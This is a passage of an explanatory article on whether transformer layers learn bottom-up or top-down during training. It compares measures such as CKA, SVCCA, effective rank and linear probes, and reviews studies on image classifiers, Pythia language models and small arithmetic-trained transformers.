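# The order in which transformer layers learn: top-down or bottom-up

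## What it means for one layer to learn before another

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in large language models. It passes a sequence, usually text, through a stack of layers. Every layer has the same design but its own weights, the numbers that training sets. Training starts from random weights and changes all the layers together over many thousands of small steps, but the layers develop at different rates. Researchers have tried for about a decade to establish which ones develop first.

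Two papers differ on which layers learn first, but their findings can both be true because they measured different quantities. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) found that in image classifiers, layers near the input mostly reached their final form first. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reported a "top-down" pattern in small transformers, strongest near the output.

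Early layers are those near the input (also called shallow or input-facing), and late layers are those near the output (also called deep or output-facing). Learning is bottom-up if early layers reach a stated condition before late layers do, and top-down if late layers reach it first. The condition always needs to be stated, and most of this section covers what it can be.

### The parts of a transformer

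Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix supplies a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream: a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. At any depth the stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. If xₗ₋₁ is the stream on arrival at layer l, the layer makes two additions:

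x′ = xₗ₋₁ + Attention(xₗ₋₁)

xₗ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention carries information from one token to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with four weight matrices, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the arithmetic. For token i, the head multiplies the token's vector by a query matrix W_Q. It multiplies the vector of every token j up to and including i by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is a score for the pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O then determine what travels, and the head adds

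Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

to the stream of token i. So W_Q and W_K fix where information comes from, while W_V and W_O fix what arrives. These are separate jobs, and even within one layer they could improve at different times.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U (distinct from the W_O inside each head) converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

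Training measures a model's error with a loss. For one prediction, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. At each training step, backpropagation uses the chain rule to work back from the loss through the layers and compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

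### Two intuitions about the order

The argument for a bottom-up order is that late layers can use only what early layers supply. An image classifier combines edges into shapes and shapes into objects, and a language model presumably needs to identify the words before it can use the grammar that links them. While the early layers are still changing, a late layer is fitting to inputs that will be different a thousand training steps later, so we would expect it to finish learning after they do.

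The loss is computed at the output, and Billa suggests "gradient proximity" as an explanation for a top-down order, meaning that the layers nearest the output receive the strongest gradient and adapt first. Another argument for this order is that the gradient reaching an early layer has passed through the weights of all the later layers. Those weights are random at the start of training, so the gradient is a poor guide to what the early layer should eventually compute.

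The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, but this order applies only within a single training step, and the optimiser updates every layer at the end of the step. Across steps, only the size and direction of the gradients can make one layer learn before another, and their size depends on the architecture. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the gradient has a direct route back to every layer, which *SiameseNorm* (2026) calls a "gradient highway". Gradient size also depends on the position of layer normalisation, an operation that rescales vectors to a standard spread. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that at the start of training, gradients grow towards the output in post-norm transformers, which normalise after each addition. In pre-norm transformers, which normalise the input to each block, gradients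 are nearly the same size at every depth. *NormFormer* (2021) finds that the early layers of pre-norm models tend to have larger gradients than the later ones.

Most large language models are pre-norm, as are Billa's small transformers, so "strongest gradient at the output" seems doubtful as a general account. The Adam family of optimisers, commonly used for transformers, weakens it further by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so a large gradient does not translate directly into a large step. A top-down order is still possible, but nearness to the loss does not establish it.

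The bottom-up intuition tends to confuse where features are in a trained network with when the layers learned them. There is good evidence for something like the claim about location, that early layers hold simpler features and late layers hold more task-specific ones. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a simple classifier on the features at each of several depths in ResNet-50, an already trained image classifier. The error in naming the image's class fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found that in a trained language model, information about the current token fades from layer to layer while information about the next one builds up. "Bottom-up" in that title refers to a token's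 path through the trained network, not to the order in which the layers finished learning.

The arrangement of features in a trained network does not show whether the early layers acquired theirs earlier in training. A model with two weights shows why. Let the prediction be w₂w₁x, where w₁ is the early layer and w₂ the late one, and let the target be x, so training must bring w₂w₁ to 1. Take x = 1 and the loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)². The gradient for w₁ is (w₂w₁ − 1)w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is (w₂w₁ − 1)w₁. If training starts from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the early weight has zero gradient, so only the late weight moves at first. With very small steps, the late weight moves 0.79 in total and the early weight 0.27. If training starts from w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the roles are reversed. Both runs reach the same function, so inspecting it would not reveal which weight moved first. Each weight's gradient also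 contains the other weight as a factor, so the layer next to the loss need not have the larger gradient.

Late features depend on early features, but the early features need not be learned, so this dependence does not show that learning is bottom-up. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already cut the error of a simple classifier from 8% to 2%. A late layer can make considerable progress using random features before the early layers improve.

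### Settling, and how to measure it

"Learns first" has at least four meanings in this literature. A layer may be the first to stop changing, the first to compress, the one that changes most, or the first to hold readable information about the task. Each is measured differently, and the measurements have biases.

A layer's representation is the set of vectors it produces for a given set of inputs. It settles when it comes to resemble its form at the end of training. A number-by-number comparison would be too strict, since two representations can hold the same content in different coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The inputs are the same n examples in both cases. Their vectors form the rows of two matrices X and Y, and one subtracts from each column its mean. Linear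 CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula amounts to listing how similar every pair of examples is under X, doing the same under Y, and comparing the lists. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others does not.

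To track how a layer settles, one computes the CKA between that layer at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and the same layer at the last checkpoint. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) does this for a family of language models, using what each block adds to the residual stream. Others use the stream itself, which at layer 10 also contains whatever layers 1 to 9 added.

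CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the examples differ most. Suppose a two-dimensional representation has one direction whose values on four examples stay at (10, 10, −10, −10), and a weaker one whose values change from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, −1, 1) late in training. The CKA between the earlier and final versions is 0.9999. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that weights all directions equally, gives an average correlation of 0.5. If the weaker direction encodes the answer to the task, the layer will seem to settle earlier under CKA than it really does.

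Judging the order of learning by when representations settle favours the bottom-up result. A layer's representation depends on its own weights and on those of every layer before it. If the early layers are still changing, a late layer's representation will usually change too, even if its own weights have stopped moving. Changes in the late weights can't alter an early layer's representation while the early weights stay fixed. So when a study finds that early layers settle first, part of the finding may come from how the layers are connected rather than from any difference in how fast each layer's weights are learned.

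### Compression, and how to measure it

Compression is a drop in the number of directions that a matrix effectively uses. The matrix may be a representation or a set of weights, and it is essential to specify which. The representation after a layer can be high-rank even when the layer's weights are low-rank, because the layer only adds to a residual stream that already contains earlier layers' contributions.

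The measurements all start from singular values. Any matrix stretches space by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are those stretch factors. In a representation with one row per input, they show how strongly the data extend along each direction. The ordinary rank counts the singular values above zero, which is nearly useless for real data, since noise or rounding error lifts almost all of them off zero. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded count. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pₖ, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

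effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

For singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is ¼, the entropy is log 4, and the effective rank is 4, the same as the ordinary rank. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the large share contributes 0.030 to the entropy and the three small ones together contribute 0.138. The entropy is therefore 0.168, which gives an effective rank of about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is also 4.

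To judge image representations without labelled data, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied effective rank to a matrix of representations, added a tiny constant to each share, and called the result RankMe. They cautioned that it should be used only to compare different runs of a given method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance. Comparing the layers of one transformer is a different use. A lower RankMe in a late layer describes that layer's geometry and does not by itself mean the layer is better or worse at anything.

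The RankMe formula, unlike CKA, does not subtract the mean, which can change the result a good deal. For example, four inputs might have vectors that differ along three directions of equal strength, with singular values of 0.01 each, while the layer adds the same large vector to all four, perpendicular to those differences, with a singular value of 0.97. The effective rank is then 1.18, as in the example above. Subtracting the mean raises it to 3 without changing how distinguishable the inputs are. A reader of the uncentred figure would wrongly think the representation had collapsed to about one dimension.

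Some studies use stable rank instead, particularly for weight matrices:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that stable rank is sometimes called "effective rank", so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. The two measures can give very different values. If each singular value is half the one before it, the effective rank approaches 4 as the matrix grows, while the stable rank never exceeds 4/3. The measures can also move in opposite directions. If a matrix goes from two singular values of 1 to one of 1 and ten of 0.3, its stable rank falls from 2 to 1.9, which counts as compression, but its effective rank rises from 2 to 9.9.

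The layer that compresses most is also not necessarily the one that compresses first. An early layer's effective rank might fall from 10 to 8 and reach its lowest point at step 200, while a late layer's falls from 10 to 2 and reaches its lowest point at step 600. The late layer compresses most, but the early layer compresses first. Comparing all the layers at one checkpoint can show which has the lowest rank at that moment, but finding which reached its own lowest point first requires a curve of each layer's rank over training.

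Compression does not imply settling either. Suppose a layer represents each of four examples with a single number. Early in training the numbers are (1, 1, −1, −1), and at the end they are (1, −1, 1, −1). Each version has just one singular value, so the effective rank is 1 both times, the lowest possible. In the numerator of the CKA, the products of the paired numbers are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to 0, so the CKA between the two versions is 0. The layer was fully compressed early in training but had not settled, because it first grouped example 1 with example 2 and later grouped it with example 3. A layer can also settle without compressing, if it keeps all its directions and stops changing at step 100. A study that finds late layers compress most therefore does not necessarily contradict one that finds early layers settle first.

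### Movement, readable information and freezing

The distance a layer has moved is the size of the difference between its current and initial weights, often divided by the size of the initial weights. This distance doesn't show when the layer learned, because the layer that moves furthest can also be the last to finish. Weights can also move without the model learning anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

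A linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Alain and Bengio used, tests whether a layer holds readable information about the task. It computes softmax(Wh + b) from the layer's vector h, and one trains W and b to predict the correct answer while leaving the model unchanged. By this measure, the first layer to learn is the one whose probe first passes a chosen accuracy during training. But in Alain and Bengio's digit experiment, probes did well even on layers that had learned nothing, so the more useful measure is the gain in accuracy over the same layer with random weights. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the model may not use it.

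If a layer counts as having learned something once a probe on its output reaches a chosen accuracy, the measure favours late layers. Information that an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a probe after layer 8 can usually read whatever a probe after layer 3 can, along with anything that layers 4 to 8 have added. Late layers will therefore often reach the chosen accuracy no later than early ones, even when an early layer computed the information.

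Settling, compression, movement and probe accuracy can show the order in which layers change, but not whether one layer's change was needed for anything else. An experimenter can test this by freezing a layer, which means holding its weights fixed for part or all of training while the other layers continue to learn. Raghu and colleagues froze lower layers one after another to save computation. To test order, the experimenter freezes a layer for a limited period and records acquisition, the training step from which the model performs a task above a set accuracy. If freezing an early layer for the first thousand steps delays acquisition by far more than a thousand steps, the layer's learning in that period mattered.

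Freezing a late layer fixes its weights, but its representation keeps changing as the layers before it change, so the representation can still settle or compress. Other layers can also take over work that the frozen layer would have done, so the layer may have been important in normal training even if freezing it causes only a short delay.

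## Image classifiers and Pythia language models: early layers settle first

Most of the evidence for a bottom-up order concerns when layers settle, and the earliest comes from image classifiers. *Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights* (March 2017) argued that a network's lower layers evolve much faster than its higher ones. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of small steps down the loss, would then in effect solve the layers one at a time from the input upwards. To test this, the paper replaced existing layers with convolutional layers, which pass small filters over an image, that had been prepared in advance and were held fixed. On three standard collections of small images, networks with the fixed layers did as well as an ordinary convolutional network or better. At least some layers can therefore work without adjusting to the rest of the network.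 Testing whether early layers settle first in ordinary training requires a different experiment, which compares a network with itself at different points in training.

### SVCCA and Freeze Training

Raghu and colleagues made that comparison with a method they called singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA. When m images pass through the network, each neuron produces a list of m numbers, one per image. SVCCA treats a layer as the set of its neurons' lists, together with every weighted sum of them. It compares two layers, or one layer at two times, in two steps. A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each layer's outputs vary most, and the method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted sum of one layer's directions and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly,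 and repeats this for further pairs. The SVCCA similarity is the average correlation:

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

where k is the number of directions in the smaller layer. Three pairs with correlations of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 give a similarity of 0.7.

The first step removes noise. Suppose a layer has 200 directions, of which 50 carry the signal and stay the same between two checkpoints, while the other 150 hold faint random noise. Canonical correlation alone would give a score of about 50/200, or 0.25, even though the signal had not changed. Without the noise directions, the score is 1. Real layers do seem to have many more directions than they need. In one layer of 512 neurons, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512.

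They trained a plain convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, much as a transformer layer does. At many points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. In both networks, the layers closer to the input reached their final representations sooner, "with the exception of the very top layers". They saw the same bottom-up order in an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a text one word at a time.

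The exception for the top layers probably comes from the labels. A ten-class classifier is trained to match them, so once it classifies most images correctly, its output must resemble its final output, however the earlier layers produce it. They also compared two trained convolutional networks that had started from different random weights, and the result fits this explanation. The first and last layers were similar, while the middle layers differed. The middle layers have the most freedom because the images constrain the first layers and the labels constrain the last ones.

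Raghu and colleagues used the bottom-up order to save computation in a procedure they named Freeze Training. They froze each layer of the convolutional network after a share of training equal to its layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 10 would stop learning 30% of the way through. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks on a similar schedule. Freezing from the bottom makes the saving large because backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer that is still learning. If the late layers were frozen instead, gradients would still have to pass through them to reach the early ones. In a ten-layer network whose layers require equal computation, the schedule avoids 45% of the backward computation.

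Freeze Training also improved average accuracy on new images over ten runs. Raghu and colleagues liken this effect to early stopping with a different stopping point for each layer. The early layers had evidently learned enough by the time they were frozen. The result is weaker evidence that they learned before the late layers, because the experiment compared Freeze Training with ordinary training, not with a schedule that froze the late layers first. The frozen layers also may not have been close to the form they would have reached with further training, because late layers can adapt to features that are only adequate. Even random layers helped in Alain and Bengio's digit experiment.

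A more recent method, *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, gives each transformer layer its own learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps. It made training up to 1.5 times faster in models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters. It sets each rate from the distribution of singular values in that layer's weights, so the speedup supports treating layers differently but isn't evidence for either learning order.

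### Flatter minima and lower frequencies

In *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) coined the term "Layer Convergence Bias" for the tendency of shallower layers in deep networks to converge faster than deeper ones. They proposed that early layers converge faster because the loss is flatter with respect to them near the weights where training ends, meaning that it rises more gently as their weights change. The gradients of those layers are therefore more stable from step to step and point more reliably toward the weights the layers should reach.

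A single weight w with loss ½aw² shows how this could work. Here a is the curvature, so a small a means a flat minimum. The gradient is aw, so with learning rate η each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. Suppose η is 0.5. If a is 1, each step halves the distance to the minimum, and 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten steps. If a is 3.8, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the weight keeps jumping across the minimum and 35% of the distance remains after ten steps. Learning is also slow if the minimum is very flat. If a is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.95 and 60% remains. Flatness therefore speeds up the early layers only when the learning rate is high enough for the late layers to overshoot.

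Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) note in *Layer-Wise Linear Mode Connectivity* that some explanations for why early layers settle first contradict each other. One explanation is that the gradients for the early layers fade as the loss falls. An early layer would then stop changing because it no longer received a usable signal, perhaps while still some way from its best weights. Similarity to the final state can't distinguish this from successful learning, because it only measures how close a layer is to where it stopped.

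Chen and colleagues also found that early layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, and late layers usually the high-frequency ones. Frequency is how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes. Networks generally fit low frequencies first. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) trained four networks, the deepest with ten hidden layers, on points around a circle, and measured how long each took to bring the fitting error down to 5%. The time grew roughly with the square of the frequency (the fitted exponents ran from 1.94 to 2.15), so a target that oscillated twice as fast took about four times as long to fit. If early layers learn the low-frequency part of a task, we would expect them to finish sooner for that reason alone.

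*Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020) divides a network at a hidden layer and studies the function that everything from there to the output has to learn. The deeper the division, the more that function shifts towards low frequencies. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because it describes the work left over once the earlier layers have done theirs. For example, if the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones, the answer flips each time the number goes up by one, which is the highest frequency possible for whole numbers. The late layers can simply copy the last binary digit, but only after an early layer has learned to extract it.

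### Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Diehl Martinez and colleagues tested the order in which transformer layers learn using Pythia, a suite of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They studied models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, which have 6, 12, 24, 24 and 32 layers. All five models saw the same text in the same order for 143,000 steps. The researchers used checkpoints from step 0 (before any training), each power of two from 1 to 512, steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps to the end. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on the last batch of training text and computed the CKA between each layer and the same layer at the last checkpoint.

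At every size, earlier layers converged to their final state faster than later ones. Larger models also converged faster on average, because more of their late layers converged early. By 20% of training, the average score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for the feed-forward blocks and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models. When a layer settles therefore depends on model size as well as depth, and a late layer in a large model can be close to its final state while most layers of a small model are still far from theirs.

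The layers may still have been learning despite these scores. In one analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, which leaves plenty of room for later change. CKA can also miss change that matters. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the principal components of a layer's representation one by one, starting from the weakest. Almost all of them had to be deleted before CKA showed a difference as large as that between two networks trained from different random seeds. The "final state" is also only where training stopped. Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end, so every layer slows down even if it has more to learn.

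Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared what each block adds to the residual stream, a choice that matters most for late layers. Suppose a model has twelve layers, and each writes one number per example into its own direction of the stream. The twelve sets of numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the first eleven layers have settled but the twelfth layer's output is still unrelated to its final output, the CKA with the end of training is 11/12, or 0.92, for the stream after layer 12, and 0 for layer 12's own addition. Judged by the stream, the last layer would look nearly settled, because most of the stream comes from the other eleven.

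Diehl Martinez and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, dividing it by the number of dimensions each matrix could use to compare models of different widths. In the smaller models, this proportion tended to fall over training in the later layers, so their weights became more compressed even though these layers settled late. In the larger models, it levelled off early in every layer. Across layers, early convergence was associated with a high effective rank in the attention weights. The Matthews coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables, was 1.00 at 70 million parameters and 0.73 at 2.8 billion. For feed-forward weights, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The coefficient of 1.00 comes from a model with only six layers, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues stress that the relationship is only correlational.

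### Later checks on Pythia

Two papers from 2025 studied Pythia with other measures. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* introduces a method that represents each layer with a dictionary of stored activations and approximates other activations as weighted sums of them. Each entry corresponds to one token in one prompt, so the similarity of two checkpoints is the number of entries their dictionaries share divided by the number that appear in either. If two dictionaries of 100 entries share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. Matching layers between separately trained copies of GPT-2 small by this score was correct 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA.

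The paper applied the measure to the 70-million, 160-million and 410-million parameter models every 10,000 steps. Only the first two layers converged to a score of 1 before the end of training, during the last third. The later a layer was, the lower its score at the next-to-last checkpoint. This order agrees with Diehl Martinez and colleagues, but the timing is very different. Many layers are already similar to their final state a fifth of the way through training when measured with CKA, while ITDA shows even the earliest layers changing for most of training.

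*Layer by Layer* (2025) followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model from step 1 to the end of training and found that the earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase. The middle layers changed most, and there the token vectors within a prompt became steadily less spread out. The paper links the early stability to the "detokenization" hypothesis, which holds that early layers mainly convert raw tokens into a basic form and then change little. This evidence is less direct than a comparison with the final checkpoint, because the paper tracks summary properties such as entropy and curvature, which can stay the same while the representation changes.

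Other summary measures show no bottom-up order. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that RankMe goes through the same three phases at every depth, and Billa reports a collapse that is strongest near the output. However, these measures track compression rather than settling.

### High scores before any training

A layer can score well early in training because it learned quickly or because it already scored well at the start. Only the score at step 0 can distinguish these two explanations. Early layers in particular are likely to start with a high score.

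CKA compares two tables of similarities, and part of each table comes directly from the inputs. For example, if two token positions hold the word "cat" and two hold "the", an early layer with random weights whose output depends only on the current word gives both "cat" positions one vector and both "the" positions another. Training changes the vectors but not the grouping. Subtracting the mean leaves a single direction that separates the two words, so the CKA between the untrained and the trained layer is exactly 1. Real text has many more words and the score would be lower, but some of the similarity that comes from the inputs would remain.

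Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured the effect in image classifiers. They compared the first layers of two random networks, which they made by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. The CKA was 0.99. For the original trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images, a pair that should have much more in common, it was only 0.95. Their correction compares the table of similarities in each representation, K, with the table for the raw inputs, K⁰. They find the multiple α of K⁰ that best fits K, and apply CKA to what is left:

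K − αK⁰

After the correction the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

The bias is strongest in shallow layers, where representations are still close to the raw input, so it pushes the results towards a bottom-up order. In another test, Cui and colleagues measured how often each measure could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of noise-filled ones. At the fourth block, ordinary CKA identified none of the 50 trained pairs, while the corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block on, neither identified any, so the correction does not fix comparisons of late layers.

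Language models have a similar problem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computed CKA between pairs of 14 language models on 800 problems. The average was 0.864 for untrained models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the models less alike. The 0.864 and the 0.99 from Cui and colleagues both show that a score of 0.8 can arise without any learning. Neither is quite the figure we need, which is the similarity between a layer at step 0 and the same layer at the end of its own training.

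A layer also resembles its later version because both share a starting point. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* reports that some layers barely change during training and can often be reset to their initial values afterwards without harm. Such a layer would look settled from the first step, although it never learned anything the network needed. Adilova and colleagues note evidence that shallow layers stay closer to their starting weights than deep ones, which would also favour the bottom-up result.

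A simple adjustment is to ask how much of the possible gain a layer has made. If s₀ is the score at step 0 and sₜ the score at step t, this is

(sₜ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Suppose an early layer's score starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 by 20% of training, while a late layer's score rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The early layer has the higher score, but it has covered only half of the distance to 1, while the late layer has covered two thirds. Diehl Martinez and colleagues included a step 0 checkpoint, so their data would allow an adjustment for starting scores, but their claim that earlier layers converge faster is based on raw scores. The ITDA result is somewhat reassuring because the first two layers of those models reached a score of 1 only in the last third of training. They were still changing until then, so they can't have settled early just because they started in their final form.

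### Changes inherited from the layers below

Even if every layer started from the same score, late layers would be at a disadvantage, because their representations change whenever the layers below them do. Measuring only what a block adds to the residual stream does not remove this dependence, because the block computes that addition from the stream.

The effect can be large. Suppose the inputs to a plain stack of layers vary equally along two uncorrelated directions, and every layer in the finished network passes both directions on unchanged. If every layer at some checkpoint still stretches one direction by 20% too much, all the layers are equally far from their final weights. But the errors multiply, so the direction is stretched by a factor of 1.2 after one layer, 1.73 after three and 2.99 after six. The CKA with the final representation is 0.98 after layer 1, 0.90 after layer 3 and 0.78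 after layer 6. A plot of these scores would show a clear bottom-up order even though no layer is ahead of any other. A transformer's residual stream would probably weaken the effect, since part of the signal bypasses each layer.

One could remove this bias by giving the checkpoint's version of a late layer the input that layer receives in the finished model, then comparing its output with the finished layer's. Any difference would come from the layer's own weights. Raghu and colleagues and Diehl Martinez and colleagues ran each checkpoint as a whole, so their scores combine a layer's own progress with that of every layer before it. This makes the exception that Raghu and colleagues found at the very top more informative, because those layers settled early even though they depend on all the others.

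Comparing weights directly also avoids the problem. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer for 400,000 steps to predict the output of a pseudorandom number generator, and tracked the cosine distance between each part's current weights and its final ones. The embedding matrix reached a usable form first, and after that the deeper layers changed more rapidly. When the model started instead from weights trained on a smaller version of the task, the embeddings were usable almost immediately and the deeper layers began adapting right away. This suggests that the deeper layers' learning had been held back by the lack of usable embeddings, as the bottom-up intuition predicts. However, the result supports only the order of embeddings before layers, and provides little evidence about the order among the three layers themselves.

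*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) also worked from weights. It fitted an exponent to the tail of each weight matrix's spectrum to summarize how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. The exponent changed more smoothly in shallow layers than in deep ones. Even so, in the encoder's first self-attention layer it fluctuated substantially early in training and levelled off only after about 50 passes through the data, so smoother change does not necessarily mean that a layer settles early.

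Upper layers can specialise before the lower layers have finished learning. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) studied attention in GPT-style language models early in pretraining, when the lower layers are still learning to route and copy information between tokens. The upper layers' attention had already become concentrated on a few tokens, and the models had come to rely on the upper query and key matrices. Delaying this specialisation improved pretraining and left the lower layers' development intact. The upper layers could still be the last to settle, because their attention may have to change again once the lower layers' features improve.

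## Small transformers on arithmetic and sorting tasks: late layers compress most

Billa's study of small transformers is the main evidence for a top-down order. It measured RankMe at each layer during training, and in every comparison the layers near the output had the lowest values when compression was strongest. These measurements support the claim that late layers compress most, but not the paper's broader description of a collapse that "propagates top-down", which implies that the collapse reaches those layers first.

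### Eight tasks in six model sizes

The models have 405,000, 1.8 million, 7.4 million, 25.2 million, 85 million and 151 million parameters. The four smallest have 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers. Each model learned all eight tasks together, at three levels of difficulty, from examples that a program generated during training. Each example consists of a task name, an input, an equals sign and an output, and the model reads and writes it one character at a time.

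| Task | Output | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | the same digits | 3 digits | 5 digits | 8 digits |
| Reverse | the digits backwards | 3 digits | 5 digits | 8 digits |
| Sort | the digits in ascending order | 3 digits | 5 digits | 8 digits |
| Compare | LESS, EQUAL or GREATER | 1-digit numbers | 2-digit numbers | 3-digit numbers |
| Parity | ODD or EVEN | 4 binary digits | 6 binary digits | 8 binary digits |
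| Add | the sum | 1 + 1 digits | 2 + 2 digits | 3 + 3 digits |
| Modular arithmetic | the remainder of x divided by p | p = 2, 3, 5 or 7 | p = 7, 11 or 13 | p = 13, 17, 19 or 23 |
| Multiply | the product | 1 × 1 digits | 1 × 2 digits | 2 × 2 digits |

Billa counts a task as acquired once a model gets at least 50% of complete answers right at three checkpoints in a row. The checkpoints are dense, and the RankMe curves use 206 of them for each of the two smallest models and 76 to 126 for the others.

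The models learned the first five tasks in the table mostly within 2,500 steps. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, which Billa calls the hard tasks, usually took longer. Modular arithmetic at level 3 took 16,000 steps in the smallest model and 5,800 in the largest. The four middle-sized models took 43,000 to 56,000 steps to learn two-digit multiplication, which the smallest and largest models never learned.

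The 50% threshold is a weak test for two of the easy tasks. Half of all binary strings have odd parity, so a model that always answers ODD scores 50%. Two random two-digit numbers are equal only 1 time in 90, so a model that always answers LESS scores 49%. This may be why the 25.2-million-parameter model "acquired" two-digit comparison at step 100. The hard tasks don't have this problem, because a model can't guess a sum or a product correctly half the time.

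### The early collapse and recovery

Billa calculated RankMe separately for each task, using the model's vectors for examples of that task. For every task, model size and layer, RankMe dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Its lowest value differed between tasks. For modular arithmetic it was about 2.0 at every model size, while for multiplication it rose with model size.

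In all 54 combinations of three hard tasks, six sizes and three random seeds, RankMe reached its minimum before the model acquired the task. This consistency is weak evidence that the two are linked, because anything that happens in the first thousand steps would also precede acquisition. The collapse is over by about step 1,000, and in the main set of runs no model acquired a hard task at level 2 before step 2,600.

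The result also depends on how learning is measured. Billa repeated the comparison using the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can improve long before the model answers correctly. In all five models up to 85 million parameters, the log-probability had already made a quarter of its eventual improvement by the time RankMe reached its minimum. When the threshold was half of the improvement, the RankMe minimum came first in every hard case in the smallest model, but in only 22% of cases in the 85-million-parameter model.

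The log-probabilities show that the models were already learning something useful while their representations collapsed, so the collapse is not a separate stage before learning. Billa prefers accuracy, which is a reasonable definition of being able to do a task, because the models still got at most 15% of answers right at the halfway point.

### RankMe falls from the first layer to the last

The layer-by-layer results cover the four models with at least four layers and at most 85 million parameters. Billa did not calculate them for the 151-million-parameter model. With eight tasks and four models there are 32 combinations, and in all 32 the last layer had a lower RankMe than the first at the collapse minimum. The value fell at each layer along the way, and the total reduction from first to last ranged from 30% to 84%. The modular arithmetic figures are near the top of that range:

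| Parameters | Layers | RankMe, first layer | RankMe, last layer | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 4 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 80% |
| 7.4 million | 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 78% |
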